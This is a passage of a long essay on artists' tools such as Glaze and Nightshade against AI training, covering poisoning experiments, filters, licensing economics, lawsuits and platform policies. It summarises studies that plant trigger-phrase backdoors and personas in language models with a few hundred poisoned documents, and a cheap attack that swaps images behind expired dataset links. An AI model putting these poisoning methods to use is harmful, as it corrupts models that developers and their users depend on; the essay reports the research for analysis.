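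The lab exploited this by perturbing a picture of, say, a statue until the captioning model described a cat. The trainer's own software then labels the statue "cat", and the old mislabelling attack works again. The poison no longer depends on the features of the image generator, since any model that trains on a statue labelled "cat" learns the wrong thing. The perturbation fooled three public captioning models between 71% and 93% of the time. After training on the mislabelled images, Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew the wrong thing for 95% of prompts about the attacked concepts, and FLUX for 99%.

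The attack used heavy doses, targeting 25 concepts at once with 125 images each, so 3,125 of the 12,500 training pairs (one in four) were poisoned. With 25 images per concept, or one pair in 20, the success rate was 58%. The more impressive result came from a model trained from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, 2.5% of them poisoned, which failed on 97% of the relevant prompts.

A trainer can process the pictures before captioning them. The table gives results for an attack that ignores this possibility and for one that uses a perturbation computed to survive JPEG compression.

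| Processing before captioning | Miscaptioned, basic attack | Miscaptioned, adapted attack | Model spoiled, basic attack | Model spoiled, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% | 4% | 94% |
| Blurring | 11% | 42% | 9% | 76% |
| Random noise | 26% | 63% | 58% | 86% |

A filter that checks whether captions match their pictures did equally well at first, removing all the poison along with 5% of the clean pictures. Once the attacker had adapted, it removed only 6% of the poison. But in these tests the attacker knew the trainer's defences in detail and acted after they were in place. Artists have to post their work before companies choose their defences, and companies don't publish their filters.

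The team also tested captioning services sold by Microsoft and Google. An attack computed on eight public models fooled Microsoft's service 42% of the time and Google's 45%. The team then fine-tuned its own copies of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the images that had fooled the services, and the resulting models failed on 82% and 73% of the relevant prompts. The researchers told both companies, and Microsoft answered that the work had no security impact, which may only mean that the attack couldn't be used to break into a system.

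### Why 250 documents can be enough

A result from language models seems to favour the artists. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data that began normally, then contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They were trying to create a backdoor, which leaves a model behaving normally until someone types the trigger.

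The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned existing models, where raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

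If 250 documents can do this to a model of any size, it is tempting to conclude that 250 pictures could ruin "dog". The difference is in the clean data. Suppose a dataset holds $N$ pictures, a share $s$ of which relate to the concept under attack. The Nightshade tests suggest that the number of poisoned images needed is about

$$n \approx 0.02\,sN$$

LAION-Aesthetic has 624,000 clean images for "dragon" ($sN$), and poisoning the concept takes about 12,500 images ($n$). In a dataset 20 times as large, with the same share of dragons, $n$ would be about 250,000, because the poison has to counteract what the model learns from every clean dragon image. A made-up trigger phrase appears in no clean document, so $s$ is practically zero and $n$ doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. It is then the fixed number of examples that the model needs to learn the pattern.

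Clean data can even help a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), small language models were trained on 600 poisoned examples to adopt a planted persona in response to the name Michael. They did so at most 8.3% of the time with up to 1,000 clean examples added, but 72% to 77% of the time with 20,000. The rate rose only when the clean examples were of the same kind as the poisoned ones, presumably because the contrast taught the models that Michael was the exception. General instruction data had no such effect. Dilution therefore does not always protect a model, though the target was again one narrow cue.

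The same distinction applies to research on images. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes an attack on LAION, which is a list of links to captioned images. Some of the links led to domains that anyone could buy, so an attacker could replace the images without changing the captions. The researchers calculated that they could have controlled enough of these domains for $1,000. They simulated the swap on their own copy of the data. With 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, a model that matches images with text mislabelled one chosen image 60% of the time. The attack changed the label of that image but not of its whole category.

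Artists could use the same gap, since most of them control the files on their own websites. If they replace an old picture with a poisoned one at the same address, anyone who later downloads from the old list gets the poisoned version. A trainer can catch the swap if the list also records a checksum of each original file.

A rare name is the closest thing artists have to a trigger phrase. When a studio launches a new character, nearly all the early pictures of it come from the studio, so a few hundred poisoned ones might teach any model that trains on them a wrong image of the character. Artists don't have this advantage with common words. A secret trigger would also be a poor deterrent, because the model works normally for everyone who doesn't know the phrase, and the company won't know there is anything to repair until someone tells it.

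Backdoors may not last, either. Souly and colleagues found that one of theirs, which switched the model from English to German, slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text. They did not test whether any of their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a product.

### Looking for damage in released models

In October 2023 Vitaly Shmatikov, who studies AI model security at Cornell, told MIT Technology Review that researchers had not yet seen poisoning attacks on modern models outside the laboratory, but that it "could be just a matter of time". Three years later there still seems to be no confirmed public case of artists' poisoned images harming a commercial image generator.

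Generators have gone on improving since 2024, which counts against the most dramatic hopes for Nightshade, since a collapse of the kind the lab produced, with "a person" coming out as noise, would be hard to hide. It is much weaker evidence against smaller damage. Companies test a new model before release and can go back to the old one, and they have no reason to announce that illustrators' images ruined a training run. Mild poisoning would also look like ordinary failure, since generators drew dogs with too many legs before anyone poisoned their training data. And if trainers have bought or built filters because of Nightshade, that is a cost of the kind the lab wanted to impose, though it would not be visible in the images.

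Nobody knows how many poisoned images are in circulation, because download counts for the tools don't show how many pictures people have altered. So the lack of damage could mean that the poison doesn't work on large models or that there has never been enough of it.

Outsiders could test for poisoning without waiting for a developer to admit it. Nightshade is supposed to give every tag a fixed target, such as cows for cars, so a researcher could run it on a few hundred common tags, note the target for each, and then prompt every new generator for the tagged subjects. Ordinary errors should not lean in any particular direction. If a new model's errors leaned towards the matching targets more than its predecessor's did, that would be strong evidence of poison in the training data. Researchers could also use LightShed to scan a large sample of recently scraped art and see what share of it carries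 the poison's fingerprint.

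## Is imperfect protection still worth having?

Forgers can strip cloaks and companies can filter out poison, but both have to spend something to do it. The SAND Lab argues that if this makes taking pictures without permission expensive enough, paying for them becomes the better deal. Critics reply that the added expense is trivial, and that artists lose more if they trust the tools and post work they would otherwise have kept private. Nobody has measured most of these amounts, but a calculation with hypothetical figures shows which ones matter.

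### A company's sum

Suppose a company wants $n$ pictures for a base model. It can buy a licence for each at a fee $L$, or it can scrape them. If it scrapes, it spends $c$ per picture on finding and cleaning protected images, and it runs a risk $P$ that enough poison survives to cause damage costing $D$ to repair. Buying is cheaper when

$$nL < nc + PD,\quad\text{which means}\quad L < c+\frac{PD}{n}$$

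The right-hand side of the second version is the highest fee the company would rationally pay.

If a company wants 100 million pictures and the licence fee is 50 cents each, licensing them costs $50 million. Scraping them instead would cost $100,000 for cleaning, at a tenth of a cent per picture, plus an expected $1 million for damage, assuming a 10% chance of a $10 million repair bill. The company would therefore pay at most 1.1 cents per picture for licences. The table shows how that maximum changes with the assumptions.

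| Assumption changed | Highest fee worth paying |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1 cents |
| Cleaning costs ten times as much | 2.0 cents |
| Damage is certain | 10.1 cents |
| Repairs cost $100 million | 10.1 cents |
| Damage is certain and repairs cost $100 million | $1.00 |

The company buys licences at 50 cents only in the last row. The cost of cleaning has little effect. EditorClean, the purifier that takes about a minute per picture on a gaming card, would cost one cent per picture on a card rented at 60 cents an hour, which is the case shown in the second row. The result depends mainly on the expected damage, $PD$, which has to reach almost $50 million before the company prefers to buy licences.

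The share of protected pictures affects $P$, but a filter can cancel most of the effect. If a company plans to collect 100 million pictures and artists have poisoned 1% of them, spread evenly over 1,000 subjects, each subject has 1,000 poisoned pictures. By the 2% ratio from the Nightshade tests, that is enough to spoil any subject with up to 50,000 clean pictures. If a filter catches 99% of the poisoned pictures, ten are left per subject, enough only for subjects with 500 clean pictures or fewer. To get 1,000 per subject past the filter, artists would have to poison 100 million pictures, as many as the company planned to collect.

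The company also partly controls how much repairs cost. If the 2% ratio holds at every scale, a small trial model trained on a random sample of the data should show roughly the same damage as the full one, at a fraction of the cost. A careful company would find the poison in the trial. The risk is greater for companies that are careless or that add new pictures to a live model every week.

Poison that every filter catches can still cost a company money. Replacing the flagged million pictures at 50 cents each would cost $500,000, and if half the pictures were poisoned, replacing them would cost $25 million. This is the best version of the lab's argument because it works even when the perturbation is easy to detect, but it depends on very wide use. If only 1% of the pictures were poisoned, most companies would do without them. The money would also go to whoever sells the replacements, who may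 not be the artists who did the poisoning.

Legal risk can outweigh all of this. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. If each scraped picture carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $3,000 payment, the risk would add $3 per picture to the cost of scraping, compared with one cent for poison in the starting example. This probably overstates the legal risk, because the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. The payment was for piracy, and scraped pictures may be treated more leniently.

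Someone who copies strangers' art for fun isn't comparing the price of a licence with the cost of removing a cloak. If a cloak makes that person copy another artist instead, it helps the cloaked artist partly by shifting the harm to the other.

### What protection costs the artist

Based on the lab's 2023 timings, cloaking a portfolio of 300 pictures would take about 36 hours on an ordinary processor, or six hours on a high-end graphics card. This can run overnight, but the artist still has to check, export and upload every result. Nightshade takes additional time. When the lab changes the algorithm to counter a new attack, anyone who wants the improvement has to repeat the process.

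Replacing old work with cloaked versions is harder than cloaking new work. An artist can swap the file on her own website and keep the page. Instagram doesn't let users swap the picture in an existing post, so she has to delete the post, lose its comments and links, and repost something her followers have already seen. These replacements also don't affect the uncloaked version that a publisher puts on its own site when a book with her art comes out.

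The visible marks are also a bigger problem for artists who work in flat colour and clean lines, where the marks show most. An art director looking through their samples may mistake the texture for bad technique.

### The charge of false security

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues said that face cloaks give "a false sense of security", and Hönig and colleagues later said the same of Glaze. The worry is that people will take risks they would have avoided if they had known how weak the protection was.

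How much harm this does depends on what the artist would have done otherwise. Let $B$ be what she earns by posting, $H$ the harm she expects from imitation if she posts without a cloak, $b$ the share of that harm she believes the cloak prevents and $a$ the share it really prevents. She posts when $B>(1-b)H$, but she is better off posting only when $B>(1-a)H$. False belief leads her to a bad decision only in between:

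$$(1-b)H < B < (1-a)H$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the expected harm from posting uncloaked work is $3,000, and that an artist believes the cloak prevents 90% of it when it really prevents 20%. She thinks posting cloaked work carries $300 of expected harm, but the real figure is $2,400, so her mistake leads her to post at a loss if posting earns her an amount between the two. An illustrator who gets $20,000 of work a year through her posts would post with or without a cloak, and even the weak one saves her $600. A hobbyist who earns $1,000 that way thinks she will come out $700 ahead and ends up $1,400 behind.

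So the charge is weakest for working professionals, whom the lab mainly had in mind, and stronger for people who could comfortably keep their work offline, such as students, hobbyists, or professionals deciding whether to show private sketches. It is stronger still for face cloaks, because the person relying on one may be hiding from somebody dangerous.

Hardly anyone has checked how often such mistakes happen. Researchers could ask Glaze users what they would have posted without it, and at what resolution, but the published surveys mostly cover whether artists would use the program. The lab's warning that Glaze is not a permanent solution should slightly help artists who read it. A tool like PATINA, which predicts whether the protection on a particular picture will hold, would help more because it corrects the artist's belief about the picture she is about to post.

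### What leaving costs

The critics' implied advice to keep valuable work off the web has drawbacks too. In late November, CNN talked to more than a dozen artists about how they were coping with AI, for a story that BNN Bloomberg also ran as *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook* (2026). Some were pausing their posts on Meta's platforms or moving to Patreon and Substack.

The immediate cause of the departures was a planned change to Meta's terms. Extracts in Slashdot's *Artists Are Quitting Facebook and Instagram* (2026) describe terms that would let automated software collect data from business accounts' outside websites, including portfolios and online shops. Meta first set the change for 30 October, then moved it to 20 November, and on 5 November postponed it indefinitely. Artists kept leaving anyway. Megan Wimberley, founder of Cowgirl Artists of America, was deleting all her Meta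 accounts, and Nicole McKay of the Guild of Artists and Artisans said that many American artists had begun to remove theirs. Nobody has published a count, and people leaving in protest are the most likely to talk to a reporter.

For many of the artists leaving Facebook and Instagram, the platforms were the main way to find clients, according to InternetUA's *Художники йдуть із Facebook та Instagram* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the story. Tim O'Brien, a board member at the Society of Illustrators, told CNN that for many artists the issue was "a question of livelihood" as well as a legal dispute.

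Leaving also does little about the copies already in circulation. Matty Burnham, a British watercolour artist, found an account making AI versions of his paintings and selling them through fake profiles on Shopify, Facebook and Instagram. He traced it to Ho Chi Minh City but never learned who ran it. InternetUA reports that strangers turned the artist Andrew Scott's work into AI videos on Instagram. One passed 50 million views, and the account continued after he complained. If Burnham or Scott closed their accounts, buyers searching for them on Instagram would find only the imitations.

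For someone in that position, even a weak cloak may be better than withdrawing. But a cloak is hard to rely on against Meta, which receives the file directly, recompresses it, and can run any filter it likes before training.

### Asking crawlers to stay out

A robots.txt file is free and doesn't alter the pictures, but it works only if crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically, obey it. For *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025), researchers at Duke University changed the instructions on their university's websites and tracked 130 self-declared bots over 40 days. Bots obeyed stricter instructions less often, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file at all.

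Network-level blocking refuses to send crawlers the page. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began in July 2025 to block known AI crawlers by default on new sites. Crawlers can get round this by disguising themselves. That August, Cloudflare set up new sites that no search engine had listed and barred all bots from them. It then asked Perplexity, an AI search company, about their contents and got detailed answers. Cloudflare concluded that Perplexity's crawler, once blocked, had returned disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity said that Cloudflare had misidentified the traffic.

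Most artists can't use either method on the sites that host their portfolios. *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, a study whose team included Shan and Zhao, surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for such tools but little knowledge of them. Many also couldn't apply them because the platform hosting their portfolio controls the robots.txt file. The study found that network-level blocking was stronger than robots.txt, but few sites used it.

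Blocking a page makes a picture harder for a model trainer to get, and cloaking makes it harder to use, so an artist with her own site loses nothing by doing both. Blocking does nothing against a forger, because anyone who can see 20 pictures can save them by hand.

### Opting out under European law

A refusal can have legal force in the European Union. A 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for computer analysis unless the owner has expressly reserved that right, for instance in machine-readable form. Research organisations may copy such works for scientific purposes even if the owner has reserved the right. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations.

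Germany's highest civil court is considering what counts as a reservation of rights, in a case brought by a stock photographer against LAION, the nonprofit that compiled the image list behind Stable Diffusion. According to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), the court will rule on 17 December. LAION had downloaded one of the photographer's pictures to check it against its caption, although the agency's website terms forbade automated collection. Two courts in Hamburg ruled for LAION, and the second thought that a prohibition written in ordinary prose had not been machine-readable by the standards of 2021.

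If the judges agree, the exact form of a refusal will matter a great deal. A perturbation is a poor form because it contains no statement that a court could read as a reservation of rights, and its makers tried to hide it. An artist in Europe who relies on Nightshade alone has probably not legally opted out, so it is worth adding a short machine-readable notice beside the picture, even though the notice may help trainers find the poisoned images.

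### Where the lawsuits stand

American and other plaintiffs filed eight new AI copyright cases in November 2026, according to *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026), published by the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Three older cases concern image generators, and none has yet resolved whether a company may train on pictures without permission.

Karla Ortiz and two other artists began *Andersen v. Stability AI* in January 2023. The case is proceeding on copyright claims against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, and a claim against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the American trademark law. In September Judge William Orrick moved a key hearing to 29 September 2027. It will decide whether the case can go ahead on behalf of a whole class of artists, and whether either side wins without a trial. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes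 the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the judge expects to grant no more delays, and that there is no trial date.

The lab describes Glaze as protection until legal efforts take hold. On this timetable, a picture cloaked when Glaze was released in March 2023 would have needed protection for four and a half years before the hearing, and longer if anyone appeals. Winning may not help every artist. American law generally requires artists to register a work before they can sue over it, and Orrick threw out Ortiz's first copyright claim in 2023 for that reason. Only artists who registered early can get the largest fixed damages, and few illustrators register early.

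In Britain, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI and mostly lost. It dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the UK (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*). Its remaining claim was that importing and distributing Stable Diffusion in Britain was a secondary infringement, because making the model's weights in Britain would have infringed copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). The judge rejected this in November 2025 because the weights do not store copies of the photographs.

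The same judge then let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which she called a question on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*. Getty took it to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, a company could no longer avoid British law just by training abroad. Getty's separate American case continues.

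The film studios' case against Midjourney is the one AI trainers should fear most, because the plaintiffs have money, registered works and recognisable characters. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. argue that Midjourney infringed their copyright both by copying their characters in training and by distributing copies to subscribers. In July, Midjourney asked the judge to reject one claim, that it is liable for what its customers generate, citing a March Supreme Court ruling that limited such liability for internet providers. The studios answered that the ruling still allows claims against a company that deliberately promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The judge had not decided by mid-October.

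Both sides have meanwhile been fighting over evidence. A June ruling, discussed in the law blog post *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026), lets the studios withhold prompts that failed to produce the pictures in their complaint. Under a protocol that a magistrate judge approved on 29 September, Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers and experts a complete copy of the pictures and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model, with captions and metadata. Someone must also declare under penalty of perjury that Midjourney left nothing out, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

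A cloak can't get an illustrator that kind of disclosure, and she can't easily afford to sue for it, but a cloak at least works from the day she posts the picture.

### Would stripping a cloak be illegal?

If the law protected cloaks as it protects the encryption on a film disc, removing one could be an offence in itself, and a company would have to weigh that legal risk as well as the expense of cleaning the images. No court seems to have ruled on this. The wording of the American statute and rulings on similar questions suggest that artists would struggle to win such protection in the United States.

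Section 1201 of the US copyright code prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a work. A measure qualifies if, in normal operation, getting access requires some information, process or treatment that the owner has authorised. In *Lexmark v. Static Control*, a 2004 dispute over printer cartridges, a federal appeals court reasoned that a lock on the back door doesn't control access to a house whose front door has no lock. The same objection applies to a cloaked painting, which anyone who visits the page can see.

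A judge applied similar logic to robots.txt in December 2025, after the publisher Ziff Davis accused OpenAI of circumventing it. The judge compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass, which doesn't control access to the lawn. A cloak does more than a sign because it interferes with what a machine can learn from a picture, but it doesn't control access to the picture.

Another part of section 1201 fits better. It covers measures that protect an owner's rights, such as the right to copy, and it forbids selling or distributing tools designed mainly to defeat them, but not using those tools. An artist would have to persuade a court that a cloak "effectively protects" a right even though the forger can still copy the file. Her best argument is that the cloak limits the making of new works based on hers, but copyright doesn't protect style as such. Even if she won, the ban would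 cover a program sold specifically to remove Glaze but not an ordinary upscaler, which has many other uses and, with a little added noise, worked best in the Zurich tests.

European law is more promising for her. The EU's 2001 copyright directive forbids the act of circumvention as well as the tools, and the measures it protects include a "transformation of the work" that achieves its protective aim. A cloak transforms the work, but Hönig and colleagues dispute whether it achieves its aim, so a company accused of stripping cloaks could cite the research on how easily they come off. That would be an odd defence, because every circumvented measure has failed at least once. But courts usually ask whether a measure works against ordinary users, who now have image generators that remove noise on request.

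### How to tell what changed a company's mind

The first lawsuit and the first cloaking tool appeared within two months of each other in early 2023, and crawler blocking spread soon after. A company that now pays for pictures, or takes fewer of them, could be reacting to any of these or to bad publicity, which has had the most visible effect in 2026.

On a Friday in July, Meta withdrew a feature it had announced earlier that week, which let people generate AI images by tagging a public Instagram account. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that the talent agency CAA had objected, asking for "clear, documented consent", and that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had advised members to turn sharing off. In announcing the withdrawal, Meta acknowledged the feedback that it had "missed the mark", according to Tubefilter's *Meta’s latest feature uses Instagram content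 for AI fodder* (2026). Its explanation for pausing the new terms in November, that it wanted to keep talking to "stakeholders", is vaguer but also suggests it was responding to objections, and Meta mentioned perturbations in neither statement.

Crediting the tools would require equally direct evidence. The best would be a document, such as a budget for filtering out poison, a message saying that a team stopped collecting from an art site because too much of it was poisoned, or a licensing contract in which the seller promises that the pictures are free of perturbations. That promise would be especially informative, since a buyer has little reason to ask for it unless perturbed pictures have caused trouble or might.

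The Midjourney data could supply another kind of evidence. Version 4 came out in November 2022, before anyone could have Glazed a picture, and version 8 came out in 2026. An expert could run a detector like LightShed over both training sets. Any hits in the version 4 set would be false alarms and would show the detector's error rate. If 3% of recent pictures on an art site carried the fingerprint, but only 0.1% of pictures from the same site and period in the version 8 set did, Midjourney had probably filtered out the pictures that carried it. If the rates matched, the perturbations hadn't kept the pictures out. But the studios' experts received the data to prove the studios' case, and the protocol keeps it in storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts, so artists may never see such an analysis.

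Comparing artists with writers and musicians would also help. Writers and musicians have lawsuits and crawler blocking, but no program as widely used as Nightshade. If companies came to pay for pictures sooner, or on better terms, than for equally valuable text and music, the tools would be part of the reason. A sharper test would compare the prices of individual pictures. Many artists post a cloaked copy on the web and keep the clean file. If perturbations matter to a company, it should be willing to pay more for that clean file than for similar work that was never cloaked.

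## Is the artists' resistance being absorbed?

Since 2023, companies that need artists as customers have turned the artists' refusal into a setting or a selling point, and some have made real concessions. Companies that train image generators have mostly carried on as before, and where they do pay for pictures, most of the money has gone to the owners of large image libraries.

### Who pays for the tools

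The owner of Adblock Plus began to earn money from advertisers by charging them to let ads through. Nothing like that has happened to Glaze or Nightshade. The lab still gives both programs away, and the Glaze Project's *Glaze and Nightshade* offered the latest version of Glaze as a download in September 2026. The lab does pay Amazon, which develops its own image generators, for the servers that run WebGlaze, the free web version.

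In December 2025 the Glaze Project announced a nonprofit called ETCH. Who funds it will matter, because research grants run out and nonprofits need donors. A donation from an AI company wouldn't weaken cloaks already online, but it might make the lab hesitate to develop new ones.

Others have tried to sell protection. Sanative AI, a start-up whose site dates from 2023, offered a perturbation much like a cloak. Anyone willing to queue could use it free, while paying members skipped the queue and could process larger pictures. Its income came from artists, so it had no reason to let AI trainers bypass the protection. It admitted that the protection was temporary and promised that artists could apply each new version with one click.

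Sanative AI also planned to sell its technology to large image-hosting sites, which is riskier. A site that cloaks pictures on upload saves artists the work, but it also receives the clean originals. It could display the cloaked pictures and sell the clean ones to companies that train models. The cloak would then protect the site's sales by making the public copies less useful for training. Sanative AI did not propose this, and a contract could forbid it, but artists who cloak their pictures before uploading them don't have to rely on that contract.

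Refusing AI altogether can sell products too. In 2024 the maker of Procreate, a popular drawing app, promised to keep generative AI out of it. A blog post, *Procreate's anti-AI pledge attracts praise from digital creatives*, called the pledge a great way to get closer to artists at a time when Adobe had annoyed its own users with AI features. The pledge resembles the work of the advertisers Thomas Frank described, who liked rebels and sold to them. But Procreate's customers wanted an app without generative AI and got one, so it is hard to say what anyone took from them.

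### ArtStation changes its default

In December 2022, artists filled the portfolio site ArtStation with protest pictures, and the site responded that month with a tag. ArtStation's *NoAI Tagging on Projects* explains how artists could add it to forbid AI training on their work. In August 2026 Epic Games sold the site to KitBash, which sells 3D models to artists. Within a month, KitBash had announced that ArtStation would block AI crawlers, as 80 Level reported in *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work*.

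| | December 2022 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New work | Tagged NoAI only if the artist asks | Tagged NoAI unless the artist objects |
| Older work | Artist can tag all of it with one setting | Site tags all of it |
| AI crawlers | Tag and terms of service forbid use of tagged work | Site also works with Cloudflare to block known crawlers |
| Selling work to AI companies | Site promises not to | Site promises not to |
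| AI-made pictures on the site | Allowed | Allowed |

ArtStation's change of default is the best evidence against absorption, because Eyeo moved its default the other way. Under the old policy, ArtStation left it to copyright law whether untagged work could be used for training. Artists can choose under either policy, so the change matters for the many who never open the settings page. The tag may also count as a machine-readable refusal under European law.

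ArtStation had commercial reasons to change its AI policy. It has over 10 million registered users, and many artists who had left said only a new AI policy would bring them back, according to Creative Bloq's *What does the sale of ArtStation and Sketchfab mean for digital artists?* (2026). Artists could also go to Cara, a rival site that once grew from 100,000 to 700,000 users in five days as artists left Meta's platforms. Plunkett (2026) reports in *ArtStation Has New Owners* that professional artists' reactions to the new policy ranged from "finally" to "fine, but it's too late". Plunkett thought both were fair, because scrapers have had years to copy the site. Tagging Greg Rutkowski's pictures now also won't remove them from a generator already trained on them.

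The protesters also wanted ArtStation to act on the AI pictures themselves, but they disagreed about how. In 80 Level's *ArtStation's Artists Have United in Protest Against AI-Generated Images*, Jon Neimeister, who led the 2D art on the game *SMITE*, objected to AI art on a site without proper tags and filters. Another artist thought tags and filters weren't enough and wanted a ban. ArtStation added a filter in February 2023. It now concedes that its labels and filters haven't kept AI pictures from crowding out other work, and it promises better ones without saying when. It still won't ban the pictures. Foley (2026), in *ArtStation is taking action against AI art*, called the ban the one question the site doesn't want to answer. Boltanski and Chiapello would expect this, since the site met the easier demand first and left those who wanted a ban with fewer allies.

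Comic-Con banned AI-made work from its art show in January 2026, within 24 hours of artists objecting, according to 404 Media's *Comic-Con Bans AI Art After Artist Pushback*. The show had accepted such work under some conditions since at least 2024. Tiana Oreglia, a concept artist whose work also appears on the Glaze site, was one of the first to notice the old rule. An art show and a portfolio site can't run without artists, which is probably why both gave way, but a company that already has the pictures is under no such pressure.

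#### A gate that could charge

Patreon, where fans pay artists directly, has also begun to block AI training crawlers across its site while still allowing search engines, 404 Media reported. Patreon and ArtStation both use Cloudflare to block these crawlers. In July 2025, Cloudflare made blocking the default for new sites and began testing a system called pay per crawl. A website sets a price per request, and Cloudflare collects it from the crawlers.

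This looks much more like Adblock Plus than any cloak does. One company runs the gate, most site owners probably keep the default, and the gate can open for a paying visitor at any time. Unlike with Adblock Plus, where Eyeo kept what advertisers paid it, the website's owner sets the price and gets the money. But on a portfolio site, that owner is not the artist. ArtStation says that it won't sell or license artists' work, and the gate stays shut as long as it keeps that promise. The promise is part of ArtStation's own policy, which a future owner could rewrite, and the site has changed hands twice in five years.

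### Who gets paid for pictures

Some AI companies pay for the images they train on. Shutterstock, a stock-picture agency, began selling training data to OpenAI in 2021, two years before Glaze came out, so the artists' tools did not prompt the first deals. In April 2024 Reuters reported that Shutterstock had also signed deals with Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple, initially worth $25 million to $50 million each. Bloomberg put Shutterstock's 2023 income from AI licences at $104 million.

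Shutterstock set up a fund to pass part of the money to the people who made the images. Its library held more than 700 million images at the time. Even if Shutterstock had kept nothing, each image would have earned less than 15 cents that year, or under $45 for a portfolio of 300. Freepik, another picture library, told Reuters that it had sold most of its archive at 2 to 4 cents an image. A portfolio of 300 would bring in $6 to $12 before Freepik took its share.

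The defaults in these schemes favour the buyer. Shutterstock includes contributors' pictures unless they opt out. Adobe trained its Firefly generator on pictures that contributors had uploaded to its stock library under the existing agreement, and gave them no way to opt out. It began paying them a yearly bonus in September 2023. Getty Images launched a generator with Nvidia that month and promised contributors a continuing share of the income from it. This is better for contributors than a single payment, since their income should grow if the generator sells well.

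Even a good scheme of this kind misses most Glaze users, who have portfolios and commissions rather than agency contracts. The clearest sign of absorption in the dispute is that the money goes first to the agencies that own large catalogues, as streaming money went first to record labels.

The word "licensed" also lost some of its meaning when Adobe promoted Firefly as a generator trained on licensed and public-domain pictures. In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5% of the training pictures had come from AI generators, including Midjourney, because people had uploaded them to Adobe's stock library. Midjourney's training data is the subject of several lawsuits. So Firefly may have learned indirectly from artists who never licensed their work, even though Adobe could still call every picture licensed.

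### Who writes the rules

In organic farming, the large firms gained a say in the standard that bound them. The nearest equivalent for AI is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with advice from around a thousand participants, and model developers had their own workshops. Signatories promise, among other things, to obey robots.txt. A coalition of organisations representing European authors, performers and other rights holders complained that the code failed to protect them.

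Robots.txt is a convenient rule for the companies because artists can't edit the file on the sites that host their portfolios. The code would help illustrators more if it gave a notice attached to a single picture the same weight as robots.txt. It also mentions other machine-readable notices, so this may happen.

#### A theory of resistance from inside Google

*Technologies of Resistance to AI* (Agnew, McKee and colleagues, 2023), by eight researchers at Google DeepMind, is one of the fullest defences of tools like Glaze. It rates ways of dealing with harm from AI by who has to agree before the method works, what skills and resources it takes, how quickly it helps, and what it risks for the person using it. Most of the usual remedies do badly on the first criterion. An audit may find a problem, for instance, but the company still has to fix it. Glaze needs only the artist's agreement, and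 the paper counts it as a success, though it can't protect work a model has already learned from.

Agnew and colleagues want a future in which datasets made without consent "cannot exist for long". They also warn of "participation washing", in which a company consults the people it affects but keeps control of the process. In September 2023 Google introduced the Google-Extended setting, which lets website owners ask the company not to train its AI models on their pages. Google-Extended isn't a technology of resistance by Agnew and colleagues' standard, because it works only if Google honours it.

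The artists lost nothing by the paper, though it could be read as an example of absorption, with Google employing its critics and carrying on as before. No one gave up Glaze because researchers at Google approved of it, and anyone can use the paper's argument against the company. Selznick's test was whether outsiders who join an organisation change what it does. A published paper can't settle that, and Google's policy on training data would be better evidence.

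#### When companies want to refuse

Agnew and colleagues considered whether powerful organisations might use such tools against the weak. They thought this was unlikely to matter much, partly because the powerful have more effective means, and partly because poisoning usually requires control of a model's training data. AI companies control one very large source of training data, the output of their own models. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use that output to build competing models, and in January 2025 the company said it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, had trained on it. Illustrators have complained since 2022 that AI companies train on their work without permission.

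In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University proposed slightly altering a language model's answers so that they remain useful to customers but teach a rival's model less. This is similar to the cloaking that artists apply to their images. A company that used the method would be protecting a model trained partly on other people's work with a version of those people's own tactic. It would also have trouble arguing that altering data to stop unauthorised training is sabotage.

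Protected pictures have also helped the other side, since LightShed's detector had to be trained on them. This is a drawback of giving the tools away, but charging for them would hardly help, because a company that wanted a few thousand examples could afford the subscription.

### From pictures to text and music

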